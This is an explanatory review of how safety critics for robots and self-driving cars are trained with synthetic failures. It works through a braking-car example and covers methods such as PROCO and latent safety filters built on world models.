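# Synthetic and Adversarially Generated Failures for Training Safety Critics

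## What a safety critic has to learn and why unsafe examples are missing

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates whether an agent, such as a walking robot or an automated car, is heading for a failure. It takes the agent's current situation, often with an action the agent is about to take, and returns a risk score. Engineers use this score to block dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The critic learns from examples, some of which have to be failures. But these failures are the collisions, falls and spills that the critic is built to prevent, so researchers generate failures on a computer and train critics on those.

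### States, policies and failures

Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. An *action* is what the agent does next, and a *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The *dynamics*, meaning the physics of the situation, then determine the next state. The agent collects rewards along the way and adjusts its policy to collect more.

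A high reward does not guarantee safety. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can earn a high reward by driving fast, which also raises its chance of a collision. Designers therefore add constraints. Some constraints cap a total, such as the expected cost of a whole trip. The paper surveys a stricter kind, which must hold at every step. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single drop violates this constraint, even if the robot's average is good. The states that violate such a constraint form the *failure set*.

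Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and its action is how hard to brake, up to a maximum deceleration a. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the wall as a line painted across the road, so that an overrun has a length in metres. The failure set is then every state with d below zero.

### Doomed states

A plain failure detector only has to recognise the failure set, and for the car a distance sensor is enough. Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The sensor detects no failure, but the car needs v²/2a = 400/12 ≈ 33.3 m to stop. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car hits the wall 2.3 seconds later at about 6 m/s.

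A state like this is *doomed*, meaning that failure has not happened yet but no available action can prevent it. The car is doomed whenever d < v²/2a. The *hazard boundary*, d = v²/2a, increases with speed, from 8.3 m at 10 m/s to 33.3 m at 20 m/s and 75 m at 30 m/s. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the same effect for a small vehicle on a race track. At higher speeds, the region in which the vehicle can still stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges.

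A safety critic's main job is to identify states from which failure can no longer be avoided. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state where catastrophe is unavoidable. In legged robots, failure often comes several steps after its cause. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) gives the example of a slight foot scuff that violates no constraint at the time but leaves the robot unable to recover a few steps later.

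How far ahead the critic must look depends on how long a failure can take once it is unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call states from which failure is unavoidable irrecoverable, and assume that failure follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters one. For a car, the upper limit is the time it takes to stop, which is 3.3 seconds in the example. The assumption suits braking and falling, but it would suit a slow leak much less well.

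The boundary can also be found directly, with a procedure that *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) adapts to recorded data. The procedure starts with every state outside the failure set. The first sweep removes the states from which every action leads to failure on the next step. Each later sweep removes the states from which every action leads either to failure or to a state already removed, until there are none left to remove. For a car at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, ten sweeps remove every state closer than 17 m. The boundary reaches 28 m after twenty sweeps and 33 m after thirty, and it settles at 33.3 m. Control theorists call the set of remaining states the viability kernel.

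For the car, a formula does all this. Most machines have no such formula, and the classical alternative is to compute the answer on a grid covering all states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about six state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A walking robot has many more than six, which is why critics are learned instead.

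### The failure-probability critic

In both standard critics, the score of a state depends on the score of the state after it, so information passes backwards in time. An equation that links these two scores is called a Bellman equation, and training adjusts the critic until its scores satisfy the equation on the available data.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic to estimate a discounted probability of future failure:

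Q = c + (1 − c) γ Q′

Q is the score of the current state and action. The label c is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. Q′ is the critic's score one step later, averaged over what may happen next. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A failure state scores 1, the state one step before an inevitable failure scores γ, the state two steps before scores γ², and so on. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

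Suppose the car's policy is to brake fully at every step, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. At 20 m/s and 30 m, the car crashes after 23 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the score is 0.99²³, or about 0.79. At 34 m the car stops in time and the score is zero. With γ = 0.9, the score at 30 m is only about 0.09 even though the car still crashes, so an engineer who blocks actions scoring above 0.1 would let this one through.

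The risk score depends on the policy as much as on the state. If the policy never brakes, a car 60 m from the wall gets a high score, although a competent driver could easily stop in time. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered a similar problem, in which data from the reckless early stages of training can make even a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic was already restraining.

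### The reachability critic

The other standard critic asks what happens under best effort, whatever the current policy does. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, and Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected it to modern learning methods. In place of a yes-or-no label it uses a margin l(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car the margin is simply the distance d. The value of a state is

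V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all available actions. In words, V is the worst margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best from here on. If V is negative, the state is doomed or has already failed. Some papers reverse the signs, so that positive means unsafe.

For the car, the solution is V = d − v²/2a. At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 40 m, V is +6.7 m, the space left after a full stop. At the same speed and 30 m, V is −3.3 m, the length of the overrun. Full braking leaves V unchanged, while each 0.1 s step of coasting at 20 m/s reduces it by 2 m. A driver starting at 40 m can therefore coast for three steps and still stop in time, but not for four.

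This equation has an awkward property as a training target. A critic that returned −100 m for every state would satisfy it too, since the smaller of any realistic margin and −100 is −100. Repeated updates need not settle on the right answer. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual repair, which Fisac and colleagues introduced:

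V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

When γ is below 1, this version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

When γ is below that limit, the boundary moves, because the discounted value gives some weight to the car's current margin, which stays large until late in the approach. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.99, V changes sign for a car at 20 m/s at just under 30 m instead of 33.3 m. With γ = 0.999, the error is less than half a metre. Wang and Zhang raise the related objections that discounted values shrink as the horizon grows and that, in some versions, the safety threshold loses its exact meaning. They train on yes-or-no membership of the safe set instead.

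### Safety filters and two kinds of error

A critic becomes useful when something acts on its score. A *safety filter* lets the policy that performs the task act while the critic rates its actions as safe, and otherwise substitutes a safer action. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe a filter that checks the state the proposed action would lead to. The action goes ahead if V is at least zero there, and otherwise a fallback policy takes over. The natural fallback, given in *CrossSafe* (2026), is to choose the action whose next state has the highest V. In the car this means leaving the driver alone until the last moment and then braking fully. Rao and colleagues criticise such filters for causing jerky motion when the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary. Srinivasan and colleagues use a softer method, in which the policy samples only from actions whose failure score is below a threshold.

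The filter depends on the critic being right, and the critic can be wrong in two ways. A *false-safe* error rates a dangerous state as safe. A critic that puts the car's boundary at 25 m makes this error at every distance between 25 and 33.3 m, and the filter will brake too late to prevent a crash. A *false-unsafe* error rates a safe state as dangerous. With the boundary at 50 m, the filter brakes 16.7 m earlier than it needs to. This doesn't cause a crash, but the car may never get close enough to do its job. Srinivasan and colleagues saw this in a simulated hand that had to rotate a cube. With a safety critic, the hand dropped the cube less often but was also worse at rotating it.

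False-unsafe errors can also be harder to correct. If a filter keeps an agent out of a region, the agent collects no data there, so it never records the safe trajectories that would correct the critic.

### Why safe data leave the boundary open

In high-stakes work, people don't deliberately crash machines to collect data. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, study how to learn from recordings with no unsafe samples, or with at most 100 unsafe transitions. They also point out that careful data collection can produce wrong labels. When an outside intervention stops a robot that gets too close to an obstacle, the critic's training data labels the last recorded state as safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

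Unsafe examples remain scarce even when the agent trains in the world. Ju and colleagues observe that as a policy improves, its unsafe events become rare, the data shift towards safe behaviour, and the critic can forget failures it has already seen. They keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This method preserves old failures but cannot add kinds that never occurred.

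Even real failures may be less useful for training than expected. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) reports that in highway driving simulations, sparse labels put the cost on the final unsafe configuration and almost none on states already dangerously close to other vehicles. A critic that learned only from these labels would detect failures but not the dangerous states that precede them.

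If the recordings contain no failures, a critic can fit them perfectly by predicting that everything is safe. Suppose the recordings come from a careful driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s this driver begins to brake at least 50 m from the wall, so the recordings contain no state at that speed closer than 50 m. Every label c is 0. If the failure-probability critic returns Q = 0 for every input, the right-hand side of its equation is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the training error is also 0.

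A critic with the true boundary does too, as does one with its boundary at 10 m or 49 m. These critics differ only on states that were never recorded. Another thousand hours of recordings from the same driver would not show which one is correct.

The reachability critic also fails to learn the boundary, even when it knows the distance to the wall. Every recorded margin is positive, and combining positive margins through minima, maxima and averages gives positive values, so nothing in the recordings makes V negative. The boundary also depends on the car's maximum deceleration, which the driver has never shown. An engineer who assumed a maximum of 4 m/s² would put the boundary at 50 m.

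Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent must visit unsafe states to learn to be safe, so they let it fail first in a setting where failure is acceptable. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s, where falls were allowed, and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s with the critic restricting its actions. It fell about 5% of the time in the second phase, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. However, their theoretical guarantee assumes that the practice data cover the states and actions that come up later. *OSIL* (2026), which trains agents on examples of unwanted behaviour, has the same limit. If the examples omit an important kind of bad behaviour, the agent may not learn to avoid it.

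Making the critic more cautious might compensate for the missing examples. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The method adds a term to the usual training error, which raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. While exploring, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Across five simulated robot domains, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

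But these agents did fail during training, and the critic learned from it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning purely online from a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times. If their extra term were applied to the careful driver's recordings, which contain no failures, it would raise the risk score of actions the driver did not take. Those include emergency braking as well as flooring the accelerator in front of the wall. Such pessimism can trade false-safe errors for false-unsafe ones, but it contains no information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

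That information has to come from another source. A *generator* is any procedure that supplies it in the form of synthetic failures. Some generators roll out a learned model of the dynamics until the simulated agent fails. Others train an adversary, called a disturbance agent, to push the main agent towards failure. A generator can also search for conditions that break a given policy, or edit recorded safe data until they violate the constraint. Each method builds its own assumptions into the failures it makes. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² in a learned model, the simulated crashes will place the boundary at 25 m, and a critic can fit every one of them while rating the stretch from 25 to 33.3 m as safe. A *generator artifact* is a regularity like this one, which comes from the generator and not from the real hazard. Because real failures are so few, it is hard to tell whether a critic trained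 on synthetic failures has learned the real boundary or an artifact.

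## Rolling out a learned dynamics model until it fails

The most direct way to make a synthetic failure is to learn from recordings how a machine moves, then crash it in simulation. A *dynamics model* is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each predicted state back in with the next action produces a simulated trajectory, or *rollout*. A model trained on the careful driver's logs could simulate the approach to the wall that the driver never made.

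### From recordings to imagined failures

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, first fits seven networks to the same recordings, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. Each network predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve over next states, and is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. PROCO then keeps the five networks that perform best on the held-back data.

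A group of models like this is an *ensemble*. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) explain in *When to Trust Your Model* that one network is not enough because the spread of a single bell curve covers only randomness in the system itself. Disagreement between the members covers *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. The members tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and to extrapolate differently where data is sparse.

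PROCO starts its rollouts from recorded states, 50,000 at a time. Janner and colleagues named this a *branched rollout* and trace it to Dyna, a 1990 algorithm whose rollouts were one step long. The model only has to be accurate for a few steps from a recorded state, and many short rollouts can still cover every stage of a task.

At each imagined step, the current policy chooses an action and PROCO adds random noise to it, so some imagined cars brake a little late. One of the five members, picked at random, predicts the next state. PROCO labels states with a *cost function*, which returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. As a precaution, it applies the cost function to all five members' predictions and records a failure if any is unsafe.

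PROCO keeps only the trajectories that contain a violation, then updates the safety critic on both these imagined failures and the recordings. The task policy and the reward critic learn from the recordings alone, so the model's errors don't enter their training data. For one simulated car task on a single graphics card, all the rollouts took only about two minutes of the roughly 2.7 hours of training.

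### Early work on imagined violations

Much of this design goes back to Thomas and colleagues. Their agent alternates between acting in its environment, refitting an ensemble of dynamics models and training on short branched rollouts. The engineer supplies a function that recognises violations, such as a fall. The rollouts are used to find the states from which a violation is unavoidable, which the engineer could not specify without knowing the dynamics.

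Thomas and colleagues use no separate safety critic. They put the danger into the reward by treating every unsafe state as a trap that the agent never leaves and that pays −C at every step from then on. The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a crash can make up for it. If failure follows within H* steps of entering a doomed state, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the condition is

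C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a car that needs up to 33 steps to stop requires a penalty C of at least 0.39. A hazard that takes 300 steps to unfold requires a C of more than 19, because discounting shrinks distant penalties.

This result assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues let the model return a set of possible next states and compute each score from the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, a property they call *calibration*, the scores are never too high. In their experiments, they averaged over the ensemble instead because it worked better. They suspect that using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

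The experiments used four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. The method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of safe-learning methods without a model, with a fraction of the violations. The robots still fell during training, so the ensemble had real failures to learn from, while PROCO's ensemble has none.

### Why ten steps are too few for the braking car

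Thomas and colleagues used rollouts of ten steps, which did slightly better than five. They note that a rollout should ideally last longer than a doomed state can take to reach failure. Ten steps are too few for the car. Starting 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it brakes fully for 23 steps of 0.1 s before it hits the wall. A ten-step rollout covers one second, in which the car travels 17 m and slows to 14 m/s. The rollout ends 13 m from the wall and shows no failure, so a procedure that keeps only violating trajectories discards it, although every state in it is doomed.

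The obvious remedy is a longer rollout, but prediction errors grow with its length. Suppose a model trained on the careful driver's logs predicts that full braking gives 5 m/s² instead of 6. Its predicted position is off by 5 mm after one step, half a metre after ten, and 2.6 m after 23, which is most of the 3.3 m by which the real car overruns the wall. Better data would help, but an accurate model requires visits to potentially unsafe states, as Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*.

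Janner and colleagues studied this trade-off for ordinary reward-seeking agents. Their bound on the gap between imagined and real performance has one term that shrinks exponentially as rollouts get longer and another that grows in proportion to their length. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough at 200 steps, but training on rollouts that long worked less well, and at 500 steps the errors were too large for effective learning.

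More recent work suggests that long rollouts can be useful. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) learns from fixed recordings with rollouts that routinely last 64 to 512 steps, and cuts a rollout off when the ensemble's disagreement becomes too large. Across 33 datasets, the method performed on par with the leading cautious methods, and it set new best results on seven. These were reward tasks, and a safety critic might gain less because the rollouts it needs move away from the data, where a disagreement limit would stop them early.

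### Bootstrapping from one rollout to the next

A short rollout can still be useful if the critic has a good score for the state where it ends. Using that score in place of the unseen future is called *bootstrapping*. For the car, the first ten-step rollout ends 13 m from the wall at 14 m/s. A second rollout from there ends at 2 m and 8 m/s, and a third hits the wall after three more steps. The critic learns from the third rollout that 2 m at 8 m/s is doomed. It can then use that score to update its score for the start of the second rollout, and use that one in turn to update the start of the first. This works only if the training procedure keeps the first two rollouts, even though they contain no violation.

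The chain also needs a rollout that starts at each link. Branched rollouts start only from recorded states, and these include neither link, because the careful driver was never closer than 24.5 m at 14 m/s or 8 m at 8 m/s.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the car can only coast or brake. The closest recorded state at 20 m/s is 50 m from the wall, and ten steps of coasting from there lead to 30 m. No rollout gets there sooner, so the doomed state at 30 m appears only as the last state of a rollout. The critic's score for that state serves as a target for the step before, but no rollout takes an action from that state, so training never corrects the score.

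Sims and colleagues showed how much such states can harm learning by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. On one hopping task, the score of a leading method fell from 112.6 to 6.1, on a scale where 100 is about expert level, even though a perfect model should have helped. The method penalises disagreement within the ensemble to guard against model errors, but the penalty had also kept the agent away from states at the edge of reach. A perfect model produces no disagreement, so the penalty disappeared. In a toy problem, correcting the scores of 0.4% of states was enough to restore learning. As a practical remedy, they train several critics and use the lowest score.

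These experiments used reward critics, whose errors grew without limit. A reachability critic's scores cannot grow this way, because its equation never lets the target for a state exceed that state's own safety margin. But the scores can still stay wrong. If the untrained network happens to rate 30 m at 20 m/s as safe, training will pass this false-safe error back to the states that lead there.

### Widening the definition of failure

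The third remedy is to widen the definition of failure so that the rollout reaches it sooner. Suppose the cost function labels every position within 15 m of the wall as unsafe. Under full braking, the car at 30 m enters this zone at the ninth step, so a ten-step rollout includes a violation. The wider definition also produces more false-unsafe errors. The hazard boundary at 20 m/s moves from 33.3 m to 48.3 m, and a car moving at 5 m/s counts as having failed at 15 m, although it could stop in about 2 m.

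PROCO widens the failure set in this way and has a large language model write the widened cost function. *Language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots, can turn an English description into program code. An earlier method, AutoCost, used evolutionary search to design cost functions, and a system called Eureka used language models to write reward functions for robots. *E²CFD* (2024) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to use a language model for cost functions in safe reinforcement learning.

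In PROCO, the prompt describes the safety rule and the meaning of each number in the state. It also asks the language model to write a function slightly more conservative than the rule, so that near-violations count as unsafe. PROCO then checks the function against data. The function has to flag all 100 real unsafe samples that Xue and colleagues kept for each task, and it should flag between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If it misses either target, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

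One task has a robot push a box while staying at least 0.3 m away from hazards and not touching pillars. The language model's first function used the stated 0.3 m limit and flagged only 2% of the safe data. When told to be more conservative, the model doubled the limit to 0.6 m, and the new function flagged 40%. PROCO accepted the third version, which used 0.45 m.

The 100 real samples revealed a different problem in a walking task with a speed limit of 2.34. The state contains the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can break the limit mid-step, a discrepancy that could not be found from the English description. A function with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 violations, and a 10% margin caught 99. The final version used 15%.

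The 0.45 m margin was chosen to meet a quota, and neither number comes from the physics of stopping. The share of safe data that a margin flags depends on who recorded the data. A careful driver spends little time near the wall, so it takes a wider margin to flag 10% of that driver's recordings than 10% of a reckless driver's. Two critics for the same car could therefore end up with different boundaries if they were trained on different drivers' data.

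### What the guarantees assume

PROCO's critic is a version of the reachability critic with one change. Written with the signs used earlier, so that negative means unsafe, its equation for imagined data is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), min max Q(s′, a′) }

The inner minimum runs over the next states s′ that the ensemble members predict, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The update therefore assumes that the agent takes its best action in the worst predicted next state. The cost function is binary, so the margin l(s) takes only two values, for example +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. Xue and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge and that the resulting critic is at least as pessimistic as the critic for any single member's dynamics.

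Their first guarantee adds two assumptions that Thomas and colleagues also used. Failure has to follow within a fixed number of steps, and the ensemble has to be calibrated, so that one of its members always predicts the true next state. If γ is close enough to 1, every doomed state then receives a negative score. The proof uses a rollout that branches into every member's prediction at every step, so one branch follows the true dynamics and ends in failure. With five members and the car's 23 steps, this rollout would have about 12 quadrillion branches. The actual algorithm follows one randomly chosen member at a time.

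The condition on γ matters because the score in a state t steps before an unavoidable failure is at most 1 − 2γᵗ. For the car at 23 steps, this bound is −0.59 with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.9 it is +0.82, which is too high to rule out a false-safe error.

Calibration is the harder requirement. Five networks trained on safe driving can all be wrong in the same direction about a hard stop, and then the worst of their predictions is still too optimistic. Xue and colleagues concede that the assumption rarely holds, and they replace it with a limit δ on the model's error per step. They also assume that similar distributions of states have similar expected violations, with a constant K that sets how similar. For labels of +1 and −1, the score of a doomed state then satisfies

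Q ≤ 1 − 2γᵗ + γᵗ t K δ

The last term accounts for model error. It contains t, the number of steps to failure, because errors add up over those steps.

This bound is the reason to use the wider failure set. With γ = 0.99 and K = 2, the car at 30 m is sure to get a negative score only if δ is below about 0.016. If failure begins 15 m before the wall, t drops from 23 to 9 and the permitted error rises to about 0.050, roughly three times as large.

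A last theorem holds regardless of the model's quality. For states in the recordings, adding PROCO to an existing method makes the safety score either negative or at least as pessimistic as before, so a bad model cannot introduce new false-safe errors there. The theorem does not limit false-unsafe errors.

### Results on tasks without unsafe data

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. In 12 tasks a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and in the other five a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from existing recordings, except the 100 samples per task used to check the cost function.

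They then added PROCO to three methods that learn from recordings. FISOR trains a reachability critic, then maximises reward where the critic predicts the agent can stay safe and minimises violations elsewhere. LSPC trains a generator of safe actions, then searches its outputs for high rewards. CAPS proposes several actions and picks the most rewarding one that meets the cost limit. The table shows averages over the 17 tasks, before and after adding PROCO. Rewards are scaled to the range found in the recordings. A task counts as safe if the scaled cost is at most 1, or 10 per episode before scaling, so an agent counted as safe may still commit some violations.

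| Base method | Mean cost | Mean reward | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |

As expected when training only on safe recordings, FISOR's critic alone could not distinguish states where a violation was unavoidable from safe ones, and the agent violated the constraints in every task. Imitating the recordings also produced dangerous behaviour, with a mean cost of 4.44, even though every violation had been removed from them.

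The fall in reward is large. In five of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO counts as safe, the scaled reward is 0.03 or less. A robot that hardly moves can meet most of these constraints, so part of the improvement probably comes from false-unsafe errors. The filter on rollouts may contribute to these errors. PROCO keeps an imagined emergency stop only if it fails, so most of the unfamiliar actions in the critic's training data are ones that go wrong.

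Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's critic with one trained with FISOR on plentiful unsafe data. Their classifications mostly matched, and PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR critic classified it as unsafe. This suggests that PROCO's critic makes few false-safe errors, although the FISOR critic was also learned and could share some of the same mistakes.

The recordings also made the method's task easier than a careful driver's recordings would, because the original data included violations, and removing the unsafe states left many of the moments just before them.

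When Xue and colleagues restored a tenth of the deleted unsafe data, the mean cost was about 0.7 with PROCO and about 7 with FISOR alone. When they restored all of it, PROCO improved safety but lost some reward. PROCO also lowered costs when added to three methods that limit total cost instead of forbidding every violation, but their mean costs stayed between about 3 and 4.3.

### Which parts do the work

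By default, PROCO rolls the model out for only one step. A car 30 m from a wall won't hit it within a tenth of a second, so the critic has to learn to foresee such crashes mostly from recorded trajectories. PROCO applies the widened cost function to these recordings too, and some of them then lead into states that count as failures. They supply the sequences of transitions that bootstrapping needs to carry the cost of a failure back to earlier states. The one-step rollouts add nearby violations that nobody recorded.

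The next table shows what happened when Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, with FISOR as the base method.

| Version | Mean cost | Mean reward | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 |
| No model rollouts | 1.27 | 0.19 | 7 |
| Recordings not relabelled | 1.01 | 0.17 | 9 |
| No noise on actions | 0.86 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Cost function not asked to be conservative | 1.51 | 0.17 | 10 |
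| Cost function not checked against data | 1.45 | 0.15 | 8 |
| All rollouts used, also for reward and policy | 0.58 | 0.05 | 13 |
| Rollouts of 2 steps | 0.87 | 0.07 | 11 |
| Rollouts of 5 steps | 4.41 | 0.15 | 5 |

Without any rollouts, the mean cost still fell from FISOR's 10.70 to 1.27, so relabelling the recordings with a wider definition of failure accounts for most of the reduction. The dynamics model matters more for the number of safe tasks, which rose from 7 to 15 with rollouts.

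Checking the cost function also lowered the mean cost, from 1.45 with no corrections allowed to 0.90 with up to five and 0.60 with up to ten. This experiment removed the 100 unsafe samples and the quota on safe data together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the real failures. The choice of language model made some difference. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same mean cost, and DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97.

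Longer rollouts did harm only in the navigation tasks. With five steps instead of one, the mean cost there rose from 0.79 to 6.18, and none of the 12 tasks remained safe. In the five speed-limit tasks, the mean cost hardly changed and all of them stayed safe. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to model accuracy. A running robot's state consists of joint angles and velocities, which are comparatively easy to predict. For a navigating robot, the model also has to predict dozens of radar readings, which change with every turn.

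Inaccurate rollouts lead to more violations even though PROCO uses them only to add warnings, possibly because too many false alarms leave the critic unable to rank actions. If every action looks unsafe, the agent has no reason to prefer the one that is actually safe.

Xue and colleagues suggest using stronger generative models to make longer rollouts reliable. Their cost functions have a separate limit, because the code computes danger from numbers in the state, such as the distance to a hazard, and a camera image doesn't provide those numbers directly. They judge that current vision-language models cannot write accurate enough cost functions for images, and that using one to assess every imagined frame would take too many resources.

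## Imagining failures from camera images with world models

Cost functions written as code cannot work directly from camera images, and some failures are hard to express as a formula. For example, it is difficult to specify when a bag of sweets will spill using positions and velocities, but easy to recognise a spill in a picture. A *world model* helps with both problems. It compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how this list changes when the agent acts. A critic can then learn from rollouts inside the model, which researchers call *imagination*.

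### From images to latent states

A world model has two main parts. The *encoder* turns an image into a latent state, and the *transition model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In one car simulation described below, each image has 49,152 colour values and the latent state has 544 numbers.

A single photograph of a wall shows how far away the wall is but not how fast the car is approaching it, and the hazard boundary depends on both. Many encoders therefore combine each new image with the previous latent state, so the new latent state can include information about speed.

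*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) used this design for an agent called Dreamer. During training, a third network learns to reconstruct each image from its latent state, so the encoder has to preserve what the image shows. Training also brings the transition model's predictions closer to the latent states the encoder computes once the next images arrive.

Each imagined trajectory starts from the latent state of a recorded moment, and the transition model predicts the later states without new images. Dreamer trains its policy and critic on these trajectories. Because latent states are small, thousands of trajectories can run in parallel. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best agent without a world model reached 786 after 100 million.

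### How Latent Safety Filters work

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a reachability critic in imagination, rather than a critic that estimates future reward, as Dreamer's does. They call the resulting system a Latent Safety Filter.

They first train a *latent failure classifier*, ℓ(z), which takes a latent state z and returns a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for a failure. It replaces the margin l(s), which for the braking car was the distance to the wall. The training data are images labelled as safe or failed, and the training error is

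L = average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

The constant δ sets how far from zero the scores should be. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.3 adds an error of 0.7, and one that scores above 1 adds nothing. If δ were zero, a classifier that returned 0 for every image would have no error. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, a small set of failures counts as much as a large set of safe images.

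The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To find doomed states, Nakamura and colleagues train a critic on the discounted reachability equation, with latent states in place of true ones:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max E[V(z′)] }

The maximum runs over actions, and E is the average over the next latent states that the transition model predicts. They set γ to 0.9999, which keeps the boundary close to where it would be without discounting.

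Averaging makes this critic less cautious than PROCO's, which uses the worst prediction of five networks. Suppose an action leads to a state with score +0.5 nine times out of ten and to a doomed state with score −1 one time in ten. The average is +0.35, so the critic rates the action as safe despite a 10% chance of an unavoidable failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that the worst of several sampled predictions could replace the average.

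Each rollout starts from the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded image, because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers may not correspond to any real image. It resets after 25 steps, which keeps the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. Training the critic causes no further failures in the environment, because the world model stays fixed during this training.

While the robot is running, the critic scores the latent state that the world model predicts for each proposed action. If the score falls below a threshold, a safety policy trained together with the critic takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for a simulated robot arm and 0.3 for a real one to allow for errors.

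### A car with a known hazard boundary

The first test used a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated Dubins car moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only go straight or turn left or right. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading, so the true hazard boundary can be computed on a grid.

This car cannot brake, so it cannot avoid a crash once it is too close to turn away. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so if it is heading for the obstacle's centre, it must start turning at least about 1.02 m from that centre. A car that starts turning slightly later hits the obstacle after about 15 steps of 0.05 s. A 25-step rollout can include both the late turn and the crash, whereas the ten-step rollouts in the braking example ended before the crash.

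Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random steering, and the simulator labelled the collisions. They compared the resulting critic with one trained by the same algorithm on the car's true state. The table gives errors as shares of all states. The F1 score combines both kinds of error, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows how often each safety policy avoided the obstacle from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable.

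| Critic's input | False-safe | False-unsafe | F1 score | Kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |
| Camera image and heading | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |

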